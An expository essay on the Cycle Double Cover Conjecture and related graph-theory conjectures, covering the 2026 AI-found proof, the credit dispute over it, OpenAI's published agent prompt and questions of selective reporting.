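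The Petersen graph needs five perfect matchings to cover its edges, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly. But we can replace every vertex of a bridgeless cubic graph with a triangle, which makes the graph claw-free. If four perfect matchings cover the new graph, it has a 5-CDC, and shrinking the triangles back to vertices gives a 5-CDC of the original graph.

Zhou and Wang proved that every bridgeless claw-free cubic graph has five perfect matchings that together cover all its edges, and four that cover at least 299/315 of them, or about 95%. If four perfect matchings covered every edge of such a graph, the 5-CDC conjecture would hold for that graph.

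### Covers with directions

Dan Archdeacon and Jaeger conjectured that every bridgeless graph has an orientable 5-CDC, in which the two even subgraphs containing each edge run along it in opposite directions. This implies both the 5-CDC conjecture and Tutte's conjecture that every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero 5-flow. Oum proves the second implication modulo 5, and the same construction works with ordinary integers. The directed even subgraphs are numbered from 1 to 5, and subgraph i carries i units of flow. If subgraph i follows an edge's reference direction and subgraph j opposes it, the edge has the value i − j. This value is never 0 and lies between −4 and 4, so the result is a nowhere-zero 5-flow.

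With four even subgraphs instead of five, the converse also holds for cubic graphs. A nowhere-zero 4-flow gives a proper 3-edge-colouring, which gives an orientable 4-CDC by Tutte's second theorem. No such construction appears to be known for five even subgraphs.

The 2026 proof does not give directions for the cycles in its cover. It adds labels modulo 2, which does not distinguish an edge from its reverse, and its equations can produce a cover that we cannot direct consistently. For example, one solution for K4 gives the three 4-cycles. If we could direct them consistently, K4 would have an orientable 3-CDC, and by Tutte's first theorem it would be bipartite, which it is not.

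Oum listed both conjectures in August 2026 without reporting a proof of either. Seymour's 6-flow theorem is still the closest general result to the 5-flow conjecture, and *The Modular Nash–Williams Theorem* (2026) gives a new proof of it. The same paper bounds the circular flow number, the smallest r for which a graph has a flow whose values are real numbers with absolute value between 1 and r − 1. For a cubic graph on n vertices that takes at least three edges to disconnect, its bounds combine to give an upper bound of 6n/(n + 2). This is exactly 5 for the Petersen graph but approaches 6 as n grows, so the method alone doesn't prove the 5-flow conjecture.

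### Covers that include a given cycle

Nobody appears to have published a proof of the strong cycle double cover conjecture, apart from claimed proofs that specialists have not accepted. It is known to hold for all cubic graphs with up to 36 vertices, from the computer search for snarks, and for some kinds of cycle. Hušek and Šámal showed that a 5-CDC including a given cycle C exists exactly when some three-bit flow has C as its set F and satisfies the parity condition.

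The clearest recent progress is Ulyanov's theorem that any dominating cycle of a cubic graph belongs to a 5-CDC. It depends on a suitable colouring of the cycle with four colours, which he obtained in July 2026 by proving Sabidussi's compatibility conjecture. Sabidussi considered a connected graph where every vertex has even degree at least 4. Such a graph has an Euler tour, a closed walk that uses every edge exactly once. He conjectured that, for any Euler tour, we can split the edges of the graph into cycles so that no cycle contains two consecutive edges of the tour.

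To apply this to a dominating cycle, we shrink each piece outside the cycle to a point. The new vertices have degree 4 or 6, and the dominating cycle becomes an Euler tour. Consecutive edges of the tour must get different colours, and every colour must appear an even number of times at each vertex. The proof that such a colouring exists has four steps:

1. Name the colours 00, 01, 10 and 11. Whenever the tour passes through a vertex, record the sum of the colours before and after. Each sum must be nonzero. If the sums at every vertex add up to 00, the tour returns to its starting colour, and the colours at each vertex also add up to 00.
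2. This doesn't quite make every colour appear an even number of times, because the four different colours also add up to 00. It is enough to require as well that 11 appears an even number of times at each vertex.
3. Restrict each vertex to three patterns of sums, one for each nonzero two-bit vector. If the tour passes through the vertex twice, for example, both sums equal that vector. The extra requirement then becomes one quadratic equation modulo 2 for each vertex.
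4. Count the solutions, at first allowing the vector 00 as well. With N vertices there are 2N unknown bits and N quadratic equations, one of which follows from the others. The degrees of the remaining equations add up to 2N − 2, which is less than the number of unknowns. By the Chevalley–Warning theorem, the number of solutions is then even. The same is true if we fix the vector 00 at some of the vertices but not all. If we fix it at all of them, there is exactly one solution. Inclusion–exclusion then shows that the number of solutions with no vector equal to 00 is odd, so there is at least one.

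Like the 2026 proof, this proof chooses a small vector at each vertex and uses parity to show that suitable choices exist. But its equations are quadratic, and it has to count solutions instead of looking for a contradiction among linear equations. It does not apply to cycles that are not dominating.

### The Petersen colouring conjecture is false

In 1988 Jaeger conjectured that every bridgeless cubic graph has a Petersen colouring, a statement that would have implied several other conjectures. A Petersen colouring of a cubic graph assigns an edge of the Petersen graph to each of its edges, so that the three edges at any vertex are assigned the three edges at some vertex of the Petersen graph.

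A Petersen colouring would let us copy a cover of the Petersen graph onto the other graph. Given an even subgraph of the Petersen graph, we take all the edges of the other graph that the colouring assigns to edges of that subgraph. The subgraph has zero or two edges at each vertex of the Petersen graph, so the edges we take also number zero or two at each vertex of the other graph and form an even subgraph. Copying the five even subgraphs that together cover each edge of the Petersen graph twice gives a 5-CDC of the other graph. We can copy perfect matchings in the same way.

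The Petersen Coloring Conjecture is false. The first counterexample, with 68 vertices, appeared on X in July 2026 in a post that credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. *A 112-Vertex Counterexample to the Petersen Coloring Conjecture* (Putman, 2026) followed in August with two graphs found with the help of OpenAI's models. Putman translated the colouring rules into logical formulas. A solver showed that the formulas have no solution, and a separate program checked the solver's proofs.

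Goedgebeur, Jooken and colleagues (2026), in *Disproving the Petersen Coloring Conjecture*, worked out why the earlier examples fail and found two counterexamples with 52 vertices. Their proof can be checked by hand. Deleting two adjacent vertices of the Petersen graph leaves eight vertices and four loose ends. Two copies of this piece and one extra vertex form a block with 17 vertices and five loose ends, of which two are red, two blue and one green. Three such blocks, arranged in a ring around a central vertex, form a graph with 52 vertices. The blue ends of each block join the red ends of the next, and the three green ends meet at the central vertex.

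Up to symmetry, a Petersen colouring can give the five ends of a block only nine patterns. In five of these, both blue ends go to the same edge of the Petersen graph, so both red ends of the next block must too. Only one pattern allows that, and following it around the ring leads to a contradiction. Goedgebeur and colleagues similarly compared neighbouring blocks to rule out the other three patterns.

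They also constructed counterexamples with every even number of vertices from 60 upwards. After checking more than seven billion graphs on 38 vertices, they concluded that the smallest counterexample has between 40 and 52 vertices. Every known counterexample contains several copies of the eight-vertex piece, which is connected to the rest of the graph by only four edges. There may still be no counterexample in which at least five edges must be removed to separate two cycles.

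Disproving this conjecture removes one route to the 5-CDC conjecture but does not refute the 5-CDC conjecture itself. Goedgebeur and colleagues found 5-CDCs for their own two graphs, the 68-vertex graph, and both of Putman's graphs. Each of these five graphs also has four perfect matchings that together cover its edges.

Jaeger showed that a Petersen colouring is equivalent to a normal colouring with five colours, which is a proper edge colouring in which each edge and its four neighbours have either three or five colours in total. Seven colours are always enough for a bridgeless cubic graph, because a three-bit flow is a normal colouring. If an edge has the value x, the other two edges at one end have values a and a + x, and those at the other end have values b and b + x. These two pairs are either identical or disjoint, so the five edges have three or five colours. Five colours are not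 always enough, and the weaker conjecture that six are is still open, although six are enough for all five of these counterexamples.

### Six perfect matchings

The Berge–Fulkerson conjecture, from 1971, states that every bridgeless cubic graph has six perfect matchings that together cover each edge exactly twice. If the graph is 3-edge-colourable, we can use each colour class twice. The Petersen graph has exactly six perfect matchings, and any two share exactly one edge. Each of its 15 edges is shared by exactly one of the 15 pairs of matchings, so the six matchings cover every edge exactly twice.

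The Berge–Fulkerson conjecture is that every bridgeless cubic graph has six perfect matchings that together cover each edge exactly twice. The edges outside each matching form an even subgraph, and the six even subgraphs cover every edge four times. The conjecture would therefore reduce the seven even subgraphs of the 1983 fourfold cover to six for cubic graphs. It is not known to imply the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, and the 2026 theorem is not known to help prove it. The two conjectures are connected mainly through Jaeger's conjecture, which implied both but is false.

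If six perfect matchings cover every edge twice, any five of them cover every edge at least once. Claude Berge conjectured that five perfect matchings are always enough to cover every edge, and Giuseppe Mazzuoccolo showed that this is equivalent to the Berge–Fulkerson conjecture. The equivalence is between the conjectures as a whole, not for each graph separately, so Zhou and Wang's five matchings for a claw-free graph don't directly give six that cover each of its edges twice.

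Two weaker conjectures are also unproved in general. *A tris of perfect matchings in bridgeless claw-free cubic graphs* (2026) discusses the Fan–Raspaud conjecture, that every bridgeless cubic graph has three perfect matchings with no edge common to all three. Any three of the six matchings would satisfy this, since no edge lies in more than two of them. In *On some perfect matching conjectures in infinite, cubic, bridgeless graphs*, Magalhães Júnior and Silva (2026) also consider an even weaker conjecture of Máčajová and Škoviera, and show that each of the three conjectures is equivalent to its version for infinite graphs.

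### Short covers

Alon and Tarsi's 7/5 conjecture states that every bridgeless graph with m edges has a list of cycles that covers every edge at least once and has total length at most 7m/5. Jamshy and Tarsi proved in 1992 that it implies the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, even though the 7/5 conjecture does not itself require any edge to be covered twice.

The Petersen graph shows that 7/5 is the smallest constant that could work. In any cover, the three edges at a vertex occur an even number of times in total, so at least 4 times. The total length of the cover is half the sum of these counts over all ten vertices, so it is at least 20. If it were exactly 20, one edge at each vertex would occur twice and the other two once. The edges that occur once would form cycles through all the vertices, which in the Petersen graph must be two pentagons. Adding these pentagons to the cover would give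 a cycle double cover that includes both, but no such double cover exists. So the total length is at least 21, which is 7/5 of the graph's 15 edges. The cycles A, B, C and D in the 5-CDC together contain every edge and have total length 21, so this is the minimum.

The same trick works for any 5-CDC. Its five even subgraphs have total length 2m, so the longest has length at least 2m/5. If we leave it out, the other four still contain every edge and have total length at most 8m/5. A proof of the 5-CDC conjecture would therefore improve the 1983 bound of 5m/3 but would not reach 7m/5. With the eight even subgraphs of the 2026 proof, the trick gives only 7m/4, which is worse than 5m/3.

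The 7/5 conjecture still seems to be open. A bridgeless graph with no cycle double cover would have refuted it. The 2026 theorem rules out such a graph, but it doesn't prove that shorter covers exist.

### Conditional results that became theorems

Other results had depended on a proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture. Adrian Bondy conjectured that every 2-connected cubic graph on n vertices with no parallel edges, other than K4, has a cycle double cover with at most n/2 cycles. The bound is on the number of individual cycles, rather than the number of even subgraphs. A cube has eight vertices, so the bound is four, and its six faces are too many. But deleting any two opposite corners leaves a hexagon, and the four hexagons we get this way cover every edge twice. K4 is an exception because two cycles could cover its edges twice only if each contained all six edges, which no cycle in K4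 does.

In 1994 Hong-Jian Lai, Xingxing Yu and Cun-Quan Zhang proved Bondy's bound for every such graph that has a cycle double cover. We have known since July 2026 that all such graphs have one, so the bound holds for all of them.

Bondy's corresponding conjecture for graphs of any degree is that a bridgeless graph on n vertices with no loops or parallel edges has a cover with at most n − 1 cycles. This bound would be the best possible, because a complete graph needs at least n − 1 cycles. Each vertex of a complete graph has n − 1 edges, and the cover must use each of them twice, for a total of 2(n − 1) uses. Each cycle through the vertex provides two of these uses, so at least n − 1 cycles pass through it. Oum notes that this version does not follow immediately from the 2026 method.

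The second conditional result is about binary matroids. A binary matroid consists of a finite set of elements and a family of subsets, called cycles, such that the sum of any two cycles modulo 2 is also a cycle. For example, the edges of a graph form a binary matroid whose cycles are the graph's even subgraphs. A coloop is an element that lies in no cycle, and it corresponds to a bridge in a graph. We get a minor by deleting some elements, which keeps only the cycles that avoid them, and contracting others, which removes those elements from every cycle.

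Some binary matroids without coloops have no cycle double cover. The smallest example is F₇*, which has seven elements and seven nonempty cycles, each containing four elements. These cycles have the same patterns as those given by the seven labels of a three-bit flow. A double cover would contain each element twice, for 14 occurrences in total, which is impossible because each cycle contributes four and 14 is not a multiple of 4.

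In 1989 Jamshy and Tarsi proved that the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture is equivalent to a statement that looks much stronger: every binary matroid with no coloops and no F₇* minor has a cycle double cover. The 2026 proof of the conjecture therefore proves this statement too.

The 5-CDC conjecture has no such extension, even to regular matroids, a smaller class that still includes all graphs. The edge cuts of a graph are the cycles of another regular matroid. The edges meeting any one vertex form a cut, and together these cuts cover every edge exactly twice, because every edge has two ends. But Linial, Meshulam and Tarsi proved that a double cover of the complete graph on n ≥ 5 vertices by cuts needs at least n cuts, so no fixed number of cycles is enough for all regular matroids.

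### How many covers a graph has

We can also strengthen the conjecture by asking for many covers. Before the 2026 proof, Hušek and Šámal conjectured that every 2-connected cubic graph with n vertices has at least 2^(n/2 − 1) cycle double covers, where two covers count as different only if their individual cycles differ. K4 meets this bound exactly, since it has two covers, one made of the four triangles and the other of the three 4-cycles.

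They have now proved this bound for every 2-connected cubic graph with a proper 3-edge-colouring. The colouring gives a two-bit flow, and the system for that flow has 7n/2 unknown bits and 3n agreement equations. Exactly one equation is redundant, so the system has 2^(n/2 + 1) solutions. Adding the same two-bit vector to every vertex shift only renames the even subgraphs, so each cover comes from four solutions. A single flow therefore gives 2^(n/2 − 1) different covers.

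For snarks the equations use three bits, and a single flow may give only one cover. But DeVos, Langhede, Mohar and Šámal proved that every cubic graph that takes at least three edges to disconnect has at least 2^(n/2 − 1) three-bit flows. Each flow has at least eight solutions, because we can rename the labels in eight ways, so the graph has at least 2^(n/2 + 2) 8-CDCs with named even subgraphs.

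This counts some covers more than once, since we can often distribute the same cycles among the eight names in several ways. To bound the number of ways, we name the cycles one vertex at a time. At the first vertex, each two of the three cycles share an edge, so all three need different names, which gives 8 · 7 · 6 choices. We then move along edges to the other vertices. At each new vertex, two of the three cycles already have names, so at most one still needs a name, and it has six choices. A cover with c cycles therefore comes from at most a constant times 6^c named 8-CDCs.

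In a graph of girth g, a cover has at most 3n/g cycles, because the cycle lengths add up to 3n. The renaming can therefore cancel the exponential growth only if g is small. Hušek and Šámal found that the number of covers still grows exponentially when the girth is at least 16. This growth is slower than they conjectured, and the conjectured bound is still open for snarks, whatever their girth.

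## What the proof owes to earlier work and why people missed it

Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, told Scientific American that the conjecture had received considerable attention and that the proof was surprisingly short. Thomas Bloom called it "a very nice proof" in comments that The Decoder reported, but he criticised OpenAI's paper for leaving out earlier work. In his view, the core ideas go back at least to the 1983 paper in which Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger covered every edge four times. He worried that someone who read only OpenAI's paper might think the AI had invented the underlying strategy.

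### The dispute over credit

OpenAI lists ten references in its paper. It credits Kilpatrick and Jaeger with the 8-flow theorem, Tutte with the theorem on flows in groups, and Szekeres with the cover that comes from an edge colouring, and it cites Jaeger's 1985 survey for the reduction to cubic graphs. It doesn't mention the 1983 paper, although Jaeger co-wrote it. The 1983 paper was not hard to find, since Open Problem Garden lists it in a bibliography on cycle covers.

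Kintali discusses several earlier links between flows and double covers but also leaves this one out. Hušek and Šámal don't cite it either, and they trace the technique further back, to Tutte's 1949 paper, which relates two-bit flows to edge colourings. They see the main novelty of the 2026 proof as the nonzero right-hand side of the agreement equations, which determine whether the two ends of every edge can have the same pair of labels.

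A simple argument supports their view of the right-hand side. If it were zero for every edge, setting every shift to zero would solve the equations, but on a snark that always fails for at least one edge. So on a snark, where Tutte's construction fails, this new term must be nonzero for some edge, whatever order we choose for the edges at each vertex.

The 2026 proof does not use the fourfold cover. But like the argument for that cover, it gets a three-bit flow from the 8-flow theorem and turns it into even subgraphs that cover every edge the same number of times.

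### Getting the 1983 cover from the 2026 cover

Suppose the 2026 proof has turned a three-bit flow f into a double cover. The cover consists of eight even subgraphs Mᵢ, one for each three-bit name i, and some may be empty. If an edge e lies in Mᵢ and Mⱼ, then f(e) = i + j.

The 1983 cover has an even subgraph Sₕ for each of the seven nonzero three-bit vectors h. Sₕ contains the edges e for which the dot product h·f(e) is 1 modulo 2. For example, S₁₀₀ contains the edges for which the first bit of f(e) is 1, and S₁₁₀ contains those for which the first two bits differ.

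Each Sₕ is the sum modulo 2 of the four Mᵢ with h·i = 1. An edge e in Mᵢ and Mⱼ remains in the sum when exactly one of these two subgraphs is among the four, which means h·i + h·j = 1. Since h·i + h·j = h·(i + j) = h·f(e), the remaining edges are exactly the edges of Sₕ.

The 5-CDC of the Petersen graph listed earlier gives an example. Name its cycles A = 000, B = 001, C = 010, D = 011 and E = 100, and leave the other three names unused. The seven even subgraphs of the 1983 cover are then:

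| h | Sum of 2026 subgraphs | Number of edges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | E | 9 |
| 010 | C + D | 9 |
| 001 | B + D | 9 |
| 110 | C + D + E | 8 |
| 101 | B + D + E | 8 |
| 011 | B + C | 8 |
| 111 | B + C + E | 9 |

Empty subgraphs don't affect the sums, so the table omits them. The lengths add up to 60, four times the number of edges in the graph.

### Why the reverse step needs new equations

We can't recover the double cover of a snark from the seven subgraphs, because adding them together only produces the same seven, and no selection of them covers each edge exactly twice. In this example, each of the seven has 8 or 9 edges, so none of them is A, B or C, which have 5 edges, or D, which has 6.

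The 1983 rule fails because it uses only the flow value of each edge. In the Petersen example, edges 01 and 38 both have the value 010, so every Sₕ contains either both or neither. But in the double cover, 01 lies in A and C, while 38 lies in B and D.

The vertex shifts let the 2026 proof give these two edges different labels. Vertex 0 has the shift 011, and its other two edges have the values 011 and 001, so edge 01 gets the labels 000 and 010. Vertex 3 has the shift 110, and its other two edges have the values 111 and 101, so edge 38 gets the labels 001 and 011. The agreement equations ensure that the shift at vertex 1 gives edge 01 the same labels as the shift at vertex 0, and that the shifts at vertices 3 and 8 agree on edge 38 in the same way.

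Flows with four bits show that the reverse step is a separate theorem. The 1983 counting argument also works for these flows, and gives 15 even subgraphs that together cover every edge eight times. If a flow comes from a double cover with four-bit names, we can again obtain each of the 15 by adding some of the cover's subgraphs. But no double cover produces the four-bit flow on K₃,₃ that we saw earlier, because its agreement equations have no solution.

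The comparison supports Bloom's view that the bibliography should include the 1983 paper, because that paper used the same flow for a closely related purpose. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the paper contained the main idea. The step from four to two requires labels that depend on neighbouring edges, and a proof that these labels can agree everywhere. Kintali also identifies this agreement as the new step.

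### The prompt and the run

OpenAI published the prompt that led to the proof. It tells the model to assume that a complete proof exists, and it rejects partial results. Up to 64 agents could work at once. The prompt doesn't divide them among fixed strategies, but gives rules for managing the search:

- Start with very different approaches, including induction, flows, embeddings and extremal arguments. Don't tell most of the agents which approach currently looks best.
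- Keep a register of approaches, grouped by their mathematical idea. If too many agents converge on one idea, move some of them to another.
- If a route stalls at a missing lemma as hard as a major theorem, mark it as blocked. Return to it only if someone proposes a materially new mechanism.
- Use adversarial agents to check every candidate proof for particular mistakes, such as treating a walk that repeats an edge as a cycle, creating a bridge during a reduction, or assuming an equivalent form of the conjecture.

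A cubic graph has an 8-CDC exactly when the agreement equations have a solution for at least one three-bit flow, so writing down the equations only restates the problem. According to the prompt's rule about blocked routes, such a route is not close to completion without a new proof of the missing lemma, which the parity argument provided.

The prompt gives little guidance towards this solution. It includes flows as one approach among many, but not three-bit flows, the 8-flow theorem or pairs of labels. However, it specifies that covers in which some edges occur "other than twice" are not enough. That description fits the fourfold cover, so whoever wrote the prompt probably knew about results of this kind.

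The prompt also includes an instruction to spend at least eight hours on the problem before thinking of returning or giving up. OpenAI says the run took just under one hour. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in enough effort. The eight-hour instruction may have discouraged the model from giving up early. The run used 64 agents, so their combined working time was at most about 64 hours.

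Some outside evidence, though only anecdotal, suggests that telling a model to assume a proof exists can help. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts, used GPT-5.2 on open problems in the winter of 2025–26. They found that it made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problems sound easier. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparison run on the cycle double cover problem without that instruction, so we can't tell how much the instruction contributed.

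### Which papers the model used

Bloom assumed that the earlier work had been "a big influence" on the proof, reasoning that AI models usually start on a problem by finding and reading related papers. This argument is weaker for this run because the prompt allowed web searches only for ordinary mathematical background and standard named theorems. It prohibited searching for a solution or for whether the conjecture was still open.

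But these limits don't rule out influence from the 1983 paper. An agent could reasonably have looked up the fourfold cover as background, or the model could have learned about it in training and not needed to search. The model could also have rederived the idea from the 8-flow theorem, since the fourfold cover takes only a short counting argument. OpenAI released the proof, the prompt and a Lean version, but none of these records what the agents read or which ideas they tried first.

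The list of references doesn't settle the question either. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof, and the coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote it up. The references may therefore have been added after the mathematics was finished, by a model that was not used in the search. Bloom's criticism of the paper still holds, because readers need to know where related ideas appeared before, even if the model found them independently.

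### Did people stop after a failed attempt?

Bloom thinks people missed the proof because the obvious attempt fails. He imagines a mathematician trying "the natural labelling", checking the linear algebra, and giving up when it doesn't work, because nobody expected the problem to be that easy. He suggests that an AI model would keep trying small variations. In the passage quoted by The Decoder, he doesn't specify which labelling he means.

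The agreement equations allow for every valid choice of labels that matches a given three-bit flow, and they always have a solution. Anyone who had written them down and tested them on a few snarks by computer would have found a double cover every time and had a strong reason to continue.

A failed attempt must therefore have used a different method. It might have used labels that break the rule at some vertex, fixed the shifts in advance, or started from a flow with more than three bits. The last mistake would have been easy to make, because mathematicians often look for an argument that works in every dimension, and the argument in this proof does not.

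Someone who had the right equations but didn't test them could also have been discouraged. At most one in eight possible right-hand sides allows a solution, and without the parity argument there is no obvious reason why the flow should always produce one that does.

Bloom's explanation fits the mathematics well, but there is no direct historical evidence for it. Nobody seems to have described trying such a labelling before July 2026, though someone may have tried, since mathematicians seldom publish ideas that fail. Specialists were using similar tools. Xie and Zhang used pairs of flows on a whole graph in 2009, and in January 2026 Máčajová, Mazzuoccolo and Tabarelli used pairs of labels on small pieces of a graph. Neither paper combined flows with pairs of labels the way the AI proof does.

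It is less clear that the AI succeeded by persisting with small variations, because its search seems to have been broad rather than long. Its instructions were to keep several different approaches going at once and to abandon stalled ones unless someone had a substantially new idea. Individual agents may still have tried many versions of the labelling, but the published documents don't show this.

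### Did the conjecture's reputation put people off?

Sutherland gave Scientific American a different explanation. Experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so the reputation can keep the problem unsolved. He presented this as a general pattern and expects AI to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

People kept working on this conjecture. At least five claimed proofs appeared between 2012 and 2023, and specialists were still publishing on double covers in the year before the AI proof. For example, Jooken and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Small Cycle Double Covers*, studied planar graphs that stay connected after any three vertices are removed. An earlier theorem had shown that such a graph on n vertices has a double cover with at most n − 1 cycles, and Jooken and colleagues proved that the number of these small covers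 grows at least linearly with n.

A weaker version of Sutherland's explanation is more plausible. Recent work by specialists mostly avoided attacking the full conjecture directly. Jooken and colleagues counted covers of graphs already known to have them, while other researchers tried to restrict what a smallest counterexample could look like or to find embeddings with few singular edges. People may have chosen these partial goals because of the conjecture's reputation, though they were also sensible research problems in their own right. We can't measure how many people considered a direct attack and decided against it.

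Bloom compared the result with OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem in May 2026. In 1946, Paul Erdős had conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI's model found a counterexample. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. That can't explain the present case in the same way, because the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture is true and people had been trying to prove it.

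### How many problems did the AI fail to solve?

Chance may also help explain why OpenAI's model solved this problem rather than another. Bloom pointed out that AI companies are attacking many open problems at once and "only reporting the successes". If a small proportion of open problems have short proofs that people have overlooked, a company that tries enough problems will find some of these proofs, even if it can't tell in advance which problems have them. If it announces only those results, people will seem to have overlooked short proofs more often than they really have.

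Some other projects did report how many problems they attempted. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, an agent from Google DeepMind solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI attempted about 4,000 problems for its October release and got results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Of those results, 63% were full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. The same article gives a rate of 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the model and the choice of problems.

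Companies don't always give these figures. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in August, it said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

There is no published success rate for the cycle double cover run either. The prompt prohibits searching for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", which suggests that OpenAI may have used the same instructions on a collection of problems. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said how many problems there were or how many the model failed to solve.
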